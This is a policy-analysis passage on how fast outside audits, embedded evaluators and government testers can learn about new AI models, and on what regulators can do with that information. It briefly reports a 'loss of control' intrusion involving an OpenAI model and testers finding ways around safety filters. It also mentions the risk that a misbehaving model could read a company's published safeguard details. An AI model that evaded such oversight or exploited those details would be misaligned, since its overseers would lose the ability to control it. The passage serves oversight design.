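Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would be too slow to give early warning of a new model. If auditors checked only the models a company was running on one day, they would have about a 12 percent chance (42/365) of finding a model during a 42-day internal-only period. If they reviewed the whole year's records, they would find it, but on average about six months after staff had used it.

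Audits are more useful for checking the faster reports, although they don't speed those reports up. An auditor could compare a year of quarterly summaries with the company's own logs to find out whether the company had omitted a model or reported an incident late. A developer that expects this comparison has more reason to report accurately, as Bisetti's study of bank holding companies suggests.

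The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could satisfy it with a single annual visit or a permanent team. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord.

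Government testers have an advantage over private evaluators because the government has their findings from the start. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI in the UK and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them.

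METR received GPT-5 three weeks before release. Government testers on the same schedule would first see a model on day 21 of a 42-day internal-only period, or about day 161 of a six-month one. They would never see a model that the company decided not to release. Governments could remove most of this delay by asking for access when a company first opens a model to its staff. They would also have to pass the results on quickly, which the Australian government failed to do with OpenAI's warning about Medicare.

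Testing has limits that no schedule can fix. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's particular settings. An early result may therefore poorly predict how the model will behave once staff give it new tools. This is a reason to repeat tests during internal use and to combine them with reports of what the model has done.

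### What faster information costs

All these remedies let more people see confidential information. Competitors could infer a company's plans from a new training run or a shift of computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of such a shift could also push rivals to speed up their own research. They suggest giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators first, and publishing summaries or releasing some facts after a short delay. This would protect most secrets, but the public would have to trust the regulators and evaluators to read the full version properly.

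Anyone who holds the information also becomes a target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reading documents on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues propose a separate confidential annex for details of how a company guards against its own staff, since a dishonest employee could use those details to avoid detection. They also want developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI model could read what they publish.

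The money involved is modest by the standards of large banks. Six evaluators working 2,000 hours each would work 12,000 hours a year, less than a quarter of the time the Federal Reserve estimates one large bank spends on daily liquidity reports. Funding has also grown quickly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

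Skilled evaluators may be harder to find than funding. One organization, METR, ran the four-company pilot, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and now has assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to stop them from carrying secrets to a rival. A ban would require more staff for the same coverage. It would also prevent an evaluator from comparing two companies directly, which is one of the main benefits a bank examiner gets from visiting several banks.

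Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. Bank examiners can return without an invitation, although they may become lenient towards banks they know well.

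*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, tries to limit this dependence. It asks companies to use several evaluators who keep full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the last condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models.

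These conditions would make evaluators more independent, but a company could still refuse to let them back in. A legal right of access would prevent that. An authority could also choose the evaluators or rotate them, as federal and state examiners alternate at some US banks.

### Information without the power to act

Faster information adds useful lead time only if someone can act on it. METR could publish its doubt about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but it could not order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic had written the threshold and would decide what to do if its models crossed it. Publicity had some effect, but Anthropic chose the timetable. After METR published, McCandlish said that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

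When the recipient can't act, other people sometimes can. Services Australia needed only a warning to take its Medicare portal offline, because it could do so without any power over OpenAI. Early warnings are valuable whenever the potential victim can protect itself. They help much less when the danger comes from a model that can access its developer's own training systems, because only the developer or an authority with power over the developer can cut off that access.

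Courts usually act after the harm is done. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case could lead to penalties or change how OpenAI behaves, but it could not have stopped the intrusion, which lasted three days.

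Legal power is not enough if officials don't use it, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors' findings went unresolved for years. An authority that received a 14-day report on a new model would need staff who could understand it and a plan for what to do next. Early notice of internal deployment would help only an authority that could act on it. The European Commission, for example, could use its existing powers before a launch if the model falls under the AI Act.
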